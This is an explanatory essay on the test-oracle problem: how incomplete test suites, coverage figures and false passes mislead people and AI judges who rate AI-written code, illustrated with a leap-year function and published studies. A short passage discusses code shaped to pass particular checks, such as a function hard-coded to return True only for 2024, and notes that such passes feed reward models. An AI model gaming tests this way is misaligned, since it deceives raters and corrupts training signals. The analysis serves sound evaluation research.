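# Incomplete Test Suites and the Test-Oracle Problem in Rating Code

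## How test results enter a code rating

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. For decades it mainly served the people who wrote and maintained the program. Now that AI models write a great deal of code, people and AI judges also consult test results when they rate that code. The ratings help rank the models or become training data for later ones. A rater who sees that code passed all its tests may naturally conclude that it is correct.

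That conclusion has two well-known weak points. A test suite is nearly always incomplete, because it tries only a few of a very large number of possible inputs. A person or another program also has to know the right result for each input, which can be hard. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem.

### The rating task

A rating starts with a request, such as "build a simple chess game". One AI model writes code for it, or two models each write their own version. A computer runs the code, and the rater (a person or an AI judge) sees the code and its execution output, which is whatever the run produced, such as test results, printed values, error messages, logs, and screenshots. The rater then scores the code or picks the better of the two versions.

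*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform of this kind. A visitor types a request and two anonymous models answer it. The platform extracts the code from each answer, installs the software packages it depends on, and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little damage. It shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that voters do not favour a model for being quick. The visitor can read the logs and error traces, use the running web page or game, and edit the code to see what changes. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The platform reveals which models wrote the code only after the vote. Voters may also judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities separately, but the overall vote combines them all.

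Other projects use finer scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 8,857 comparisons of answers to coding requests in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which the chipmaker NVIDIA collected for training. Raters with work experience in software engineering scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, so no single rater could declare a tie. At least three people judged every pair, and the researchers averaged the three scores that agreed best. This guards against a careless rater, but not against a mistake that all three make because they relied on the same misleading evidence.

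The guidelines for these raters also included a scale from 1 to 5 for the correctness of each answer on its own, and reserved the 5 for a response that is "completely correct". A rater who gives code a 5 is therefore making a claim about everything the code does, including what it does on inputs that nobody has tried.

A rater may see test results directly, as when a prepared suite runs and the screen shows "12 of 12 passed". Often there is no prepared suite, and the rater tests the program by hand without calling it testing. Someone who plays a generated chess game for a minute makes perhaps ten moves and judges by eye whether the program handled each one properly. Those ten moves are a small test suite, which probably does not include castling or en passant. The gap between what a rater tries and what the program can do widens as programs grow. By July 2026, users of Arena (2026), a public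 site for comparing AI models, could build and compare applications with databases and full back ends. Much of what these applications do never appears on the screen.

An AI judge can take the visitor's place. Zhuo and colleagues set up a version of the task in which a model receives the request and the two answers and must choose A, B or a tie. In one condition, it also receives logs and screenshots from running the answers. The judge cannot click on anything, so the only execution output it has is what somebody else decided to collect.

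### Where the scores go

One use of the scores is to rank models. BigCodeArena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning pairwise results into a single scale. Each AI model *i* gets a strength β<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A model whose strength is one unit higher than its rival's wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best account for all the votes. It receives no information about why people voted as they did, so a vote for code that only seemed to work counts as much as a vote for code that did work. On 19 June 2026, Arena's web-development leaderboard was based on 391,241 votes on 90 models. Such votes also measure more than correctness. LMArena's *The Next Stage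 of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, published under the site's earlier name, lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste among the things voters assess.

The other use is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would like a given answer to a request. (The Bradley–Terry formula is commonly used here too, with the reward model's score for an answer in place of a model's strength.) Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts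 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". One reason is that, as Lambert notes, the answer a rater chose is often only better than the alternative on offer, and both may be wrong.

For some tasks, developers can do without a rater. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines whether the model earns its reward, and for code that check is usually a test suite. The test result is then the score itself, rather than one piece of evidence that a rater weighs with others.

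### Tests, specifications and oracles

A test case pairs an input with a check on the result. A test suite is a set of test cases, and code passes the suite when it passes every case.

The specification is what the code should do. It may be a long document, one line in a chat window, or an intention the requester never spelled out. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) defines it as the program's "true requirements". A written description can leave some of these out or get them wrong. Code is correct when it meets the specification on every input it might receive.

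An oracle is whatever determines whether the result for a given input is right. Most often it is an expected value that a programmer typed into the test, but it can also be a second program that computes the same thing in another way, or a person looking at the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that where no automated oracle exists, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. People can disagree about what is correct, so two users of the same program may have different oracles.

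A suite gives a false pass when wrong code passes it, and a false failure when correct code fails it. The research literature often uses other names. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call a test that passes when it should fail a "false negative", and one that fails when it should pass a "false positive", because in testing the "positive" result is the alarm. Their definitions apply to one test at a time, but a rater usually wants to know about the whole suite. Even for a very small program, a single test's result can be classified differently from the suite's.

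### The leap-year function

Suppose the request is for a function that checks whether a given year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be.

An AI model answers with this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
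    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder when the year is divided by 4, so the function returns True for every year that 4 divides and False for all others. The test suite has two cases:

```python
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
```

Dividing 2023 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the function returns False. Dividing 2024 by 4 leaves no remainder, so it returns True. Both tests pass. They also run the function's only line of working code, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of the code's lines or branches that the suite runs) reports 100%. The rater sees both passes and the coverage figure.

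The code is still wrong, because it returns True for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap years in every 400 years and this function finds 100, so it gives the wrong answer for three years in each cycle. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a rater who tries a birth year, the current year and a few others will probably miss the errors.

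Both tests correctly pass, because the function returns the right answer for 2023 and for 2024. Neither test on its own is a "false negative" in the sense of Harman and colleagues. The suite as a whole gives a false pass because it is missing tests that the function would fail.

Now add a second candidate to make the task a comparison:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
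```

The second function follows the full rule. It passes the same two tests and produces the same output as the first. A rater who looks only at the output has no reason to prefer the second function, and might even vote for the first because it is shorter and easier to read. If that vote goes into a training set, it teaches the reward model to prefer the wrong program.

False failures are just as easy to produce. Suppose someone adds a third test expecting False for the year 2000, because they remembered that century years are usually not leap years but forgot that those divisible by 400 are. The correct function now fails the suite, while a function that never treats a century year as a leap year passes all three tests despite being wrong about 2000.

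### From "passed" to "correct"

A correct program gives the right result on every test, by definition. The rater's inference runs the other way, from right results on some tests to a correct program, and that direction is not valid as it stands. Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is the classic statement of the point. Yet people rely on the inference constantly, and often with good reason, so it must be drawing on something besides the pass itself. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

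The code passed its tests.

1. The inputs tested would expose any fault in the code.
2. The checks demand what the task demands, no less and no more.
3. The result would recur where the code will be used.
4. The code was not shaped to pass these particular checks.

Therefore, the code is correct.

In the leap-year case, the first premise fails because neither 2023 nor 2024 could expose a fault that appears only in century years. The other three premises look sound. The expected values are correct for those two years, whole-number arithmetic like this gives the same answer on any ordinary computer, and a person might check only for divisibility by 4 as a shortcut in good faith.

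Small changes to the example would break the other premises. If the tests checked only that the function returns True or False, not whether that answer is correct, they would require less than the task does, and almost any function would pass. If they required the function to print "Yes" when that wasn't in the request, they would require more than the task does, and correct code would fail. The third premise would fail if the function reported on the current year, read from the computer's clock, and the test expected True. The same code would then pass the test in 2024 but fail it in 2025.

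An example relevant to the fourth premise is a function whose only line is `return year == 2024`. It passes both original tests but is wrong about every other leap year.

The fourth premise matters because raters hardly ever know that the first one holds. If they knew for certain that the first three held, the fourth would add nothing, because code that passes tests able to expose any fault is correct however it was written. In practice, raters judge the first premise by thinking of the mistakes programmers usually make and asking whether the tests would catch them. This judgement is less reliable for code written to satisfy particular tests, because its faults tend to lie in cases the tests do not cover. For example, a rater could learn something from running two tests on an honest attempt at the leap-year rule, but almost nothing from running them on a function built around the numbers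 2023 and 2024.

A rater can seldom be sure of any of the four premises, so this section first considers how much weight to give a pass when each is only more or less likely. The sections below then examine the premises in the order given.

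## How far a passing test suite should change a rater's belief

### Dijkstra's remark

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing never shows the absence of bugs, based on a calculation about hardware. His university had a computer that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. At tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any test that finishes in a reasonable time covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

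A single failed test proves that the code is incorrect, provided that the test expects the right result and the fault lies in the code rather than the machine that ran it. If the set of possible inputs is unbounded, no finite number of passes can prove the code correct, because someone could change a correct program's answer on one untested input and the program would still pass every test.

Dijkstra's remark has limits. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that if a function accepts only a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Dijkstra also meant the remark for programs that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Someone who reads the code can do better. In a companion piece, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes studying a mechanism's internal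 structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

The second leap-year function from the previous section uses the year only to check its divisibility by 4, 100 and 400, and only four combinations of results are possible. The years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 cover all four. A rater who has read the code and seen the right result for those years therefore knows that the function is right for every year. A rater who hasn't read the code can't conclude this from the same four passes, because the function might still be wrong for another year, such as 2100.

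Few of the programs raters see are this simple. A rater who has read the code and seen it pass its tests is usually still unsure, and has to decide how much more confident the pass should make them.

### Bayes' rule for a test suite

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a test suite it needs three numbers. Let *p* be the rater's belief, before seeing any results, that the code is correct. Let *s* be the chance that correct code passes the suite, and *f* the chance that wrong code passes it. After a pass, the belief should be

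$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

After a failure, it should be

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

If 60% of programs are correct (*p* = 0.6), and the suite passes 95% of correct programs (*s* = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.30), then out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct and 570 of those pass. The other 400 are wrong, and 120 of those pass. So 570 of the 690 passing programs are correct, and a pass raises the rater's belief that a program is correct from 0.60 to about 0.83. Of the 310 programs that fail, 30 are correct, so a failure lowers that belief to about 0.10. It stays above zero because this suite sometimes fails correct code.

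At a belief of 0.83, a rater who gave top marks for correctness to every program that passed would be wrong about one time in six.

Now suppose the suite is weaker, and wrong code passes it 60% of the time. The 570 deserved passes are joined by 240 undeserved ones, and a pass raises belief only to about 0.70. The screen shows the same thing in both cases. What has changed is the ratio *s*/*f*, by which a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct. It was about 3.2 for the stronger suite and is about 1.6 for the weaker one. Extra tests that do not change this ratio add nothing, however many there are. (The figures here are only illustrative, though researchers have measured false-pass rates for real suites.)

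Suppose a rater compares two programs that both pass the stronger suite, and each has an independent 0.83 chance of being correct. In about 29% of such pairs, exactly one program is correct, and the rater can't tell which from the test results.

Choosing *p* is often hard, and some researchers have tried to do without it. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, proposed a way to calculate how many test points guarantee correctness with a given probability, assuming nothing in advance about how likely faults are. Later researchers used the chance that a faulty program would pass the tests to calculate a "confidence" that a program has no faults.

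Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, showed that the confidence level a program earns by passing tests can badly mislead anyone who reads it as the probability that the program is correct. They imagined 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. Every program that passes earns "95% confidence", but about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass along with the 200 perfect ones, so a program that passes has only a 0.29 chance of being perfect. They also imagined two programs, one by "notorious incompetents" and one by the best company in the field. After passing the same few tests, both would have the same confidence level, though nobody would trust them equally. A rater therefore still has reason to consider the difficulty of the task, the model's usual performance on such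 tasks, and the code itself after the tests have passed.

The assumptions behind inferring "correct" from "passed" affect the calculation through *s* and *f*. Inputs that miss the fault raise *f* but leave *s* unchanged, since correct code passes whatever inputs the tester chooses. Checks that are too lenient also raise *f*, while checks for something the task never asked for lower *s*, because correct code then fails. When results vary with the machine, the clock or chance, *s* can fall and *f* can rise, because a given run may fail correct code or pass faulty code. An *f* estimated from ordinary programs is too low for code that someone has tailored to pass these particular checks.

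*BACE* (2026), a method in which a language model generates code and tests side by side, treats each test result as a reading from a noisy sensor. It assigns separate probabilities to correct code passing a broken test, wrong code passing a valid test, and wrong code passing a broken test. It assumes that correct code always passes a valid test, so it doesn't account for results that vary from run to run.

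*CVeDRL* (2026) estimates the false-pass chance from coverage. If *v* is the chance that a generated test makes a valid check, and *c* is the share of the code's branches that the tests run, correct code passes a test with probability *v* and wrong code passes with probability of roughly 1 − *vc*. A pass is then evidence of correctness only if *v* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). With half the branches covered, more than two thirds of the checks must be valid, and below that level a pass should make the rater *less* confident in the code. But the approximation gives coverage too much weight. In the leap-year example, every check was valid and coverage was 100%, so the formula gives a false-pass chance of zero, yet the wrong function passed.

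### What a run of passes shows about the failure rate

There is an older statistical approach that gets its numbers from counting tests. Let θ be the probability that a program fails on an input drawn in the way its users would draw one. If the draws are independent, the program passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate would make a long run of passes surprising. To find the rate at which the run would have only a 5% chance, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for θ:

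$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on a program's failure rate is about 1%. For the suite in which "12 of 12 passed", it is 22%, so even if those twelve inputs were random draws from real use, the program might fail on one input in five.

The Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about θ. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random testing with a prior and with information about how likely each input is. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the expected failure rate after *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 7% after twelve passes.

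Engineers have used this kind of reasoning on a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility company that wanted to show that its emergency shutdown system would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. For 99% confidence the system had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. (The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives 4,602.)

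Littlewood and Wright mainly studied what should happen if the system failed partway through the test. They point out that if testers fix the fault and restart the same test after each failure, the system will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate. The earlier failure is also evidence, and by their calculation, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand should, once repaired, have to handle another 5,635 without failing. A rater who sees only the final, successful run of a program that someone has repaired several times doesn't see the evidence from its earlier failures.

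The method becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low, because a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

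Most code that raters see does not need to be nearly that reliable. A more basic problem for raters is that a program that rarely fails can still be incorrect. The uniform prior spreads belief over all possible failure rates and assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. A rater who starts from it can become very sure that failures are rare, but will never come to believe that the program is correct, however many tests it passes.

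Bertolino and Strigini avoid this by giving perfection a prior probability of its own, *p*. If each test has a chance *h* of exposing a faulty program, the belief after *n* passes is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-h)^n}.$$

This is Bayes' rule for a suite again, with *s* equal to 1 and *f* equal to (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first leap-year function gives the wrong answer for 3 years in every 400, so a test on a year drawn at random from the whole cycle exposes the fault with probability 0.0075. The chance that a hundred such tests all miss it is 0.9925<sup>100</sup>, or about 47%. If the code must be either this function or a correct one, a rater who was 60% confident that it was correct should be only 76% confident after a hundred passes. Bringing the chance of missing the fault below 5% would take 398 tests.

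That calculation assumes all years are equally likely, but real users don't enter all years equally often. If people use the function only to check the birth years of living customers, they will never enter a year that it gets wrong. A million passes would then accurately show how well the function works for that purpose, even though it is still incorrect for other years.

### When the tests are not random draws

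The 3/*n* bound assumes that test inputs are drawn randomly and independently from real use, but in a typical test suite a programmer or an AI model picks them, often starting with the most obvious ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. A dozen hand-picked cases may be far better or far worse than a dozen random ones, and a rater can't tell which from the number of cases alone.

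Testers in other fields can often infer what happens between their measurements. If a beam has held one tonne and three tonnes, an engineer can reasonably expect it to hold two. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can assume this continuity in software, where failures come from specific and unobvious combinations of events. For example, a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four is right about 2096 and 2104 but wrong about 2100.

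A second passing suite adds less evidence when its tests overlap with the first suite's. Suppose code passes the stronger suite from the earlier example, then a second suite with the same error rates. If the two results were independent given whether the code is correct, the rater's belief would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. But if the second suite tries the same kinds of input, any wrong program that passed the first will also pass the second, and belief should stay at 0.83. For example, adding 2028 and 2032 to a suite that already has 2024 doubles its length but still leaves century years untested.

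Successive inputs to a running system often resemble one another. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, cite earlier work on how failures cluster when a system's inputs move into a region where it fails and stay there. They studied how much confidence an assessor can justify while doubting that test runs are independent. In some of their scenarios, a long enough run of successes *lowers* the assessor's confidence. This can happen because an unbroken run is also what one would expect if each result largely repeated the one before.

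Another reason later passes are weaker evidence than earlier ones is that testing tends to remove the faults that show up most often, leaving those that are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A rater who plugs an average value of *h* into the formula above will therefore be overconfident, because the wrong programs that could still pass after fifty tests are mostly those whose faults the tests were unlikely to hit.

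Finally, the 3/*n* bound counts all failures alike, whether the program misplaces a button or deletes a customer's records. A rare fault can do more damage than all the common ones together, which can affect the choice of tests. The reactor's shutdown system has nothing to do in ordinary running, and thousands of randomly chosen hours would hardly have tested it. So the utility drew its test cases only from situations in which the reactor had to shut down, such as a pipe break with a loss of coolant.

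### Why one boundary test can outweigh a hundred random ones

A boundary test uses an input at the point where the required behaviour changes, such as a century year. It is useful to the extent that it catches mistakes programmers actually make. Suppose a rater gives a leap-year function a 0.6 chance of being correct, a 0.3 chance of checking only for divisibility by 4, and a 0.1 chance of wrongly treating every century year as an ordinary year. The last mistake affects only one year in 400. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

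| Tests passed | Chance that the "divisible by 4" version passes | Chance that the "no century years" version passes | Belief that the function is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 100 random years | 47% | 78% | 0.73 |
| 1900 only | 0% | 100% | 0.86 |
| 1900 and 2000 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Passing the two original tests should not change the rater's belief, because all three versions pass them. A single test on 1900 is stronger evidence than tests on a hundred random years. Tests on 1900 and 2000 together establish whether the code is correct, as long as the rater's list of possible mistakes is complete.

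A tester who picks inputs this way can't use the 3/*n* bound, because those inputs no longer resemble ordinary use. A failure rate has to refer to somebody's pattern of use, but a tester who asks whether a program is correct, instead of how often it fails, can choose the inputs most likely to reveal a fault. Bertolino and Strigini count this freedom as an advantage of asking about correctness.

Some inputs are hard for nearly every programmer to handle correctly, which helps a tester guess where to look. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

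How much a single test rules out also depends on how the code is designed. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) proved in *Skeleton Coding* that two designs for the same task can allow the same number of possible programs but need very different numbers of tests to identify the right one. With 1,024 possible programs, a favourable design lets each well-chosen test eliminate half of the remaining programs, so ten tests are enough. In an unfavourable design, each test eliminates at most one program, so identifying the right one takes 1,023 tests, and ten tests would leave only a 1 in 1,014 chance of having it.

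If a leap-year function works by dividing the year by 4, 100 and 400, the right result for 1900 is good evidence that it also handles 2100, 2200 and 2300 correctly, but if it looks up each year in a long table, that result confirms only one entry. A rater can't tell from the test output which method the function uses and has to look at the code.

Tests that check only returned values cannot detect violations of some requirements, however many tests there are. Golatkar and colleagues point out that two programs may return identical results on every input while one of them is unacceptable because it uses too much memory or is too hard to maintain.

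Boundary tests depend on somebody thinking of the boundary. The 1.00 in the table holds only if the function is one of the three versions that the rater considered. A function that fails for the year 0, or for years entered as text, would still pass on both 1900 and 2000. Random testing can sometimes find faults that nobody predicted, if it generates the right kind of input and the faults are not too rare.

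## Coverage and missing edge cases

The first premise in the argument from "passed" to "correct" is that the tested inputs would expose any fault in the code. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require a complete list of the faults. Raters often get a coverage figure with the test results. Coverage measures only which parts of the code ran during testing, so even a figure of 100% does not guarantee that the tests would expose every fault.

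### Statement, branch and path coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the tests, so an `if` is fully covered only if its condition is true at least once and false at least once. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the code that the tests follow, with each possible combination of outcomes counted separately.

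This version of the leap-year function makes two decisions:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    leap = False
    if year % 4 == 0:
        leap = True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        leap = False
    return leap
```

A single test on 1900 runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Both conditions are true for 1900, which leaves the two false outcomes untested and branch coverage at 50%. A second test on 2023, for which both conditions are false, brings branch coverage to 100%. A third test on 2024 makes the first condition true and the second false. The remaining combination is impossible because every year divisible by 100 is also divisible by 4. The three tests therefore cover every path that any year can take, and the function gives the right answer on all three, but it still gives the wrong answer for 2000.

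Path coverage is the most demanding of these measures, and it is infeasible for most programs. Thirty `if` statements in a row allow up to 2<sup>30</sup> paths, more than a billion, and a loop that can repeat any number of times allows an unlimited number.

### Running a line is not checking it

A suite containing only the years 1900 and 2023 would have complete branch coverage. Changing `leap = True` to `leap = False` makes the function return False for every year, but both tests still pass. The test on 1900 runs the altered line, but a later line overwrites the value before the function returns it.

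More often, the check ignores part of the result. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives the example of a method that builds a piece of XML from an opening tag, some content and a closing tag. Its test checks only that the result contains the closing tag, so it would still pass if someone deleted the line that inserts the content.

Maton and colleagues used three methods to search 30 classes from six open-source Java projects for lines that tests run but don't check. The first traces backwards from each check to the statements that influenced it. It found that 459 of the 1,480 statements the tests ran (31%) had no influence on any check. The second deletes as many lines as possible without changing how the tests behave. It classed 583 statements (39%) as unchecked, though 345 of those came from a single class. The third removes or neutralises one statement at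 a time and reruns the tests. It found only 67 statements (5%) that could be removed or neutralised without making a test fail.

The three lists had little in common, so a percentage of "unchecked" code means little unless the method is also given. The tests were weakest on the shortest list, of 67 statements, where they caught a median of 32% of the small faults the researchers planted, against 76% and 50% for the other two lists. The study ran only each class's own test file, so tests elsewhere in a project may catch some of the faults these missed.

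Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, ran a more direct experiment on branches. For each branch outcome that a project's tests covered, their tool forced the decision to go the other way and reran the tests that had reached it. Across eleven open-source Java projects, the tests covered 32,944 outcomes. In 5,999 cases (18.2%), the forced change altered what the program did and no test failed. Of the 2,609 methods with perfect branch coverage, 867 had at least one such outcome. One of these methods turns a command-line option into text. The tests covered all eight of its outcomes, but seven could be reversed without any test failing, because the tests checked only that the text existed and began in a certain way.

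An unnoticed flip does not always mean the test suite is weak. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of them by hand. In eight, the change did not affect any result that mattered (one only controlled logging), and one was a side effect of the measuring tool. In two, the result changed but the tests did not check it. The remaining eleven needed a different input to be caught, because the program gives the same answer with or without the flip on the inputs the tests used. The most common problem in this small sample was therefore a missing test case, in code that the coverage report had marked as covered.

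### Coverage and fault detection

Suites with higher coverage might still catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They drew random suites from each program's own tests, 1,000 at each fixed size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for 31,000 in all. They scored each suite by the share of mutants it caught, where a mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change.

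The study measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well one ranking predicts another. Across suites of all sizes, τ between coverage and the share of mutants caught ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the program and the type of coverage. But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually run more code and catch more mutants than a suite of three. Comparing only suites of equal size always lowered the correlation, usually to a low or moderate level. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from about 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the share of mutants caught no better than statement coverage did.

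One weakness of the study is that Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that mutants missed by a program's full suite behaved exactly like the original, and left them out. In one program, this meant discarding 35% of the mutants. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes himself, also argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that it was a mistake to hold suite size fixed in the main comparison. Developers write a test to exercise something new, and the suite grows as a result. They don't pick a fixed number of tests at random. If coverage improves a suite partly by prompting more tests, holding size constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

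Chen and colleagues instead picked tests one by one, keeping a test only if it added coverage, and tried the resulting suites on 231 real faults from open-source projects. These suites did better than random ones of the same size. Coverage is therefore a useful guide for deciding what to test next, at least until everything is covered. It is much less useful as a final mark, because a rater who sees only coverage figures can't distinguish a suite that catches a fault from one with the same coverage that misses it. When the same researchers cut suites that caught a fault down to smaller ones that still reached full coverage, the smaller suites often missed the fault.

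Low coverage is easier to interpret. If the tests never ran a third of the code, passing them provides no evidence about what that third does, and the rater knows which code to inspect.

### Faults of omission

A fault of omission is code that is missing because the programmer forgot a rule or never thought of a case. Coverage cannot flag it, because coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests run. The leap-year function above has no line about divisibility by 400, so the coverage report has no line to mark as untested.

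Very short programs can have the same problem:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function has one statement, no decisions and one path. A test that expects 3 for the list `[2, 4]` gives full coverage on all three measures. On an empty list, the function divides by zero and crashes. A careful programmer would have added a line for that case. The same test would then score lower because it wouldn't reach that line, and a coverage report could show the gap.

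Suppose two AI models answer the same request, and only one writes extra code to handle bad input. When the same small test suite is run on both programs, the more careful program has more untested branches and therefore lower coverage. A rater who treats coverage as a sign of quality may then give the more careful program a lower rating.

### How testers find edge cases

Code may omit a rule that the specification requires, so testers choose inputs based on the specification. They divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the specification treats alike, and test at least one input from each. The leap-year rule gives four classes, and 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 each belong to a different one. Testers who use these classes will test a year like 2000 even if the programmer forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years.

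*Covered Is Not Checked* gives the example of a method that decides whether two intervals are adjacent, meaning that they touch without overlapping. The original test tried a touching pair and an overlapping pair, but no pair that lies apart. Adding a test with the intervals 0–10 and 15–20 covers no new branch outcomes, but it catches an easy mistake that both original cases miss, which is to check whether the first interval ends *at or before* the start of the second instead of exactly there.

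Programmers often make mistakes at the boundary between two classes of input. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the code checks `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. Tests with orders of £20 and £80 cover both outcomes of the decision and pass, but only an order of exactly £50 reveals the fault. Boundary-value analysis means testing at each limit and just to either side of it, in this case at £49.99, £50 and £50.01.

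Limits often come in pairs, and it is easy to test one and forget the other. One of the unnoticed flips that Rahman and colleagues examined was in a Java library for validating data. The tests tried a maximum value at 2<sup>53</sup>, beyond which the usual floating-point format cannot represent every whole number, but did not try the matching case for a minimum value.

Inputs can also be unusual in combination. A bug report for seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. Data can be missing from neither input, only x, only y, or both. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the project's test for the fix tried only the case where both had missing data. One AI-written fix removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the remaining lists differed in length. It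 passed that test but failed when data was missing from x alone. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations, so testers usually have to choose which ones to test.

Empty, huge, and malformed or unusual inputs are worth trying on almost any program. Empty inputs include a blank form, a list with no items and a file of zero length. Size matters because a program that gives right answers on ten records may take an hour on a million. Malformed or unusual inputs include letters in a number field, a date such as 31 February and a name with an apostrophe. In under a minute, a rater with a running to-do app can submit an empty task, paste in a very long title and add the same task twice.

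An unexpected result on an unusual input is a fault only if the program should have done something else, and a one-line request may not specify the correct behavior. If nobody said what the mean of an empty list should be, a crash with a clear error message may be as good as any other result.

### False passes in exercises and contests

The best evidence on how often these gaps matter comes from re-examining code that had passed its tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an AI system for programming contests, reports an early audit of this kind. The system's developers checked how reliable the tests were in three collections of problems: APPS, HumanEval and their own CodeContests. From each collection, they picked 50 problems that the second-smallest of their five models had "solved" according to the tests, and read one passing solution to each.

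| Collection | Average tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, strengthened | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

HumanEval had the fewest tests per problem but half the false passes of APPS, probably because its problems are simpler. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how often incorrect code passes, unless the problems being compared are similar.

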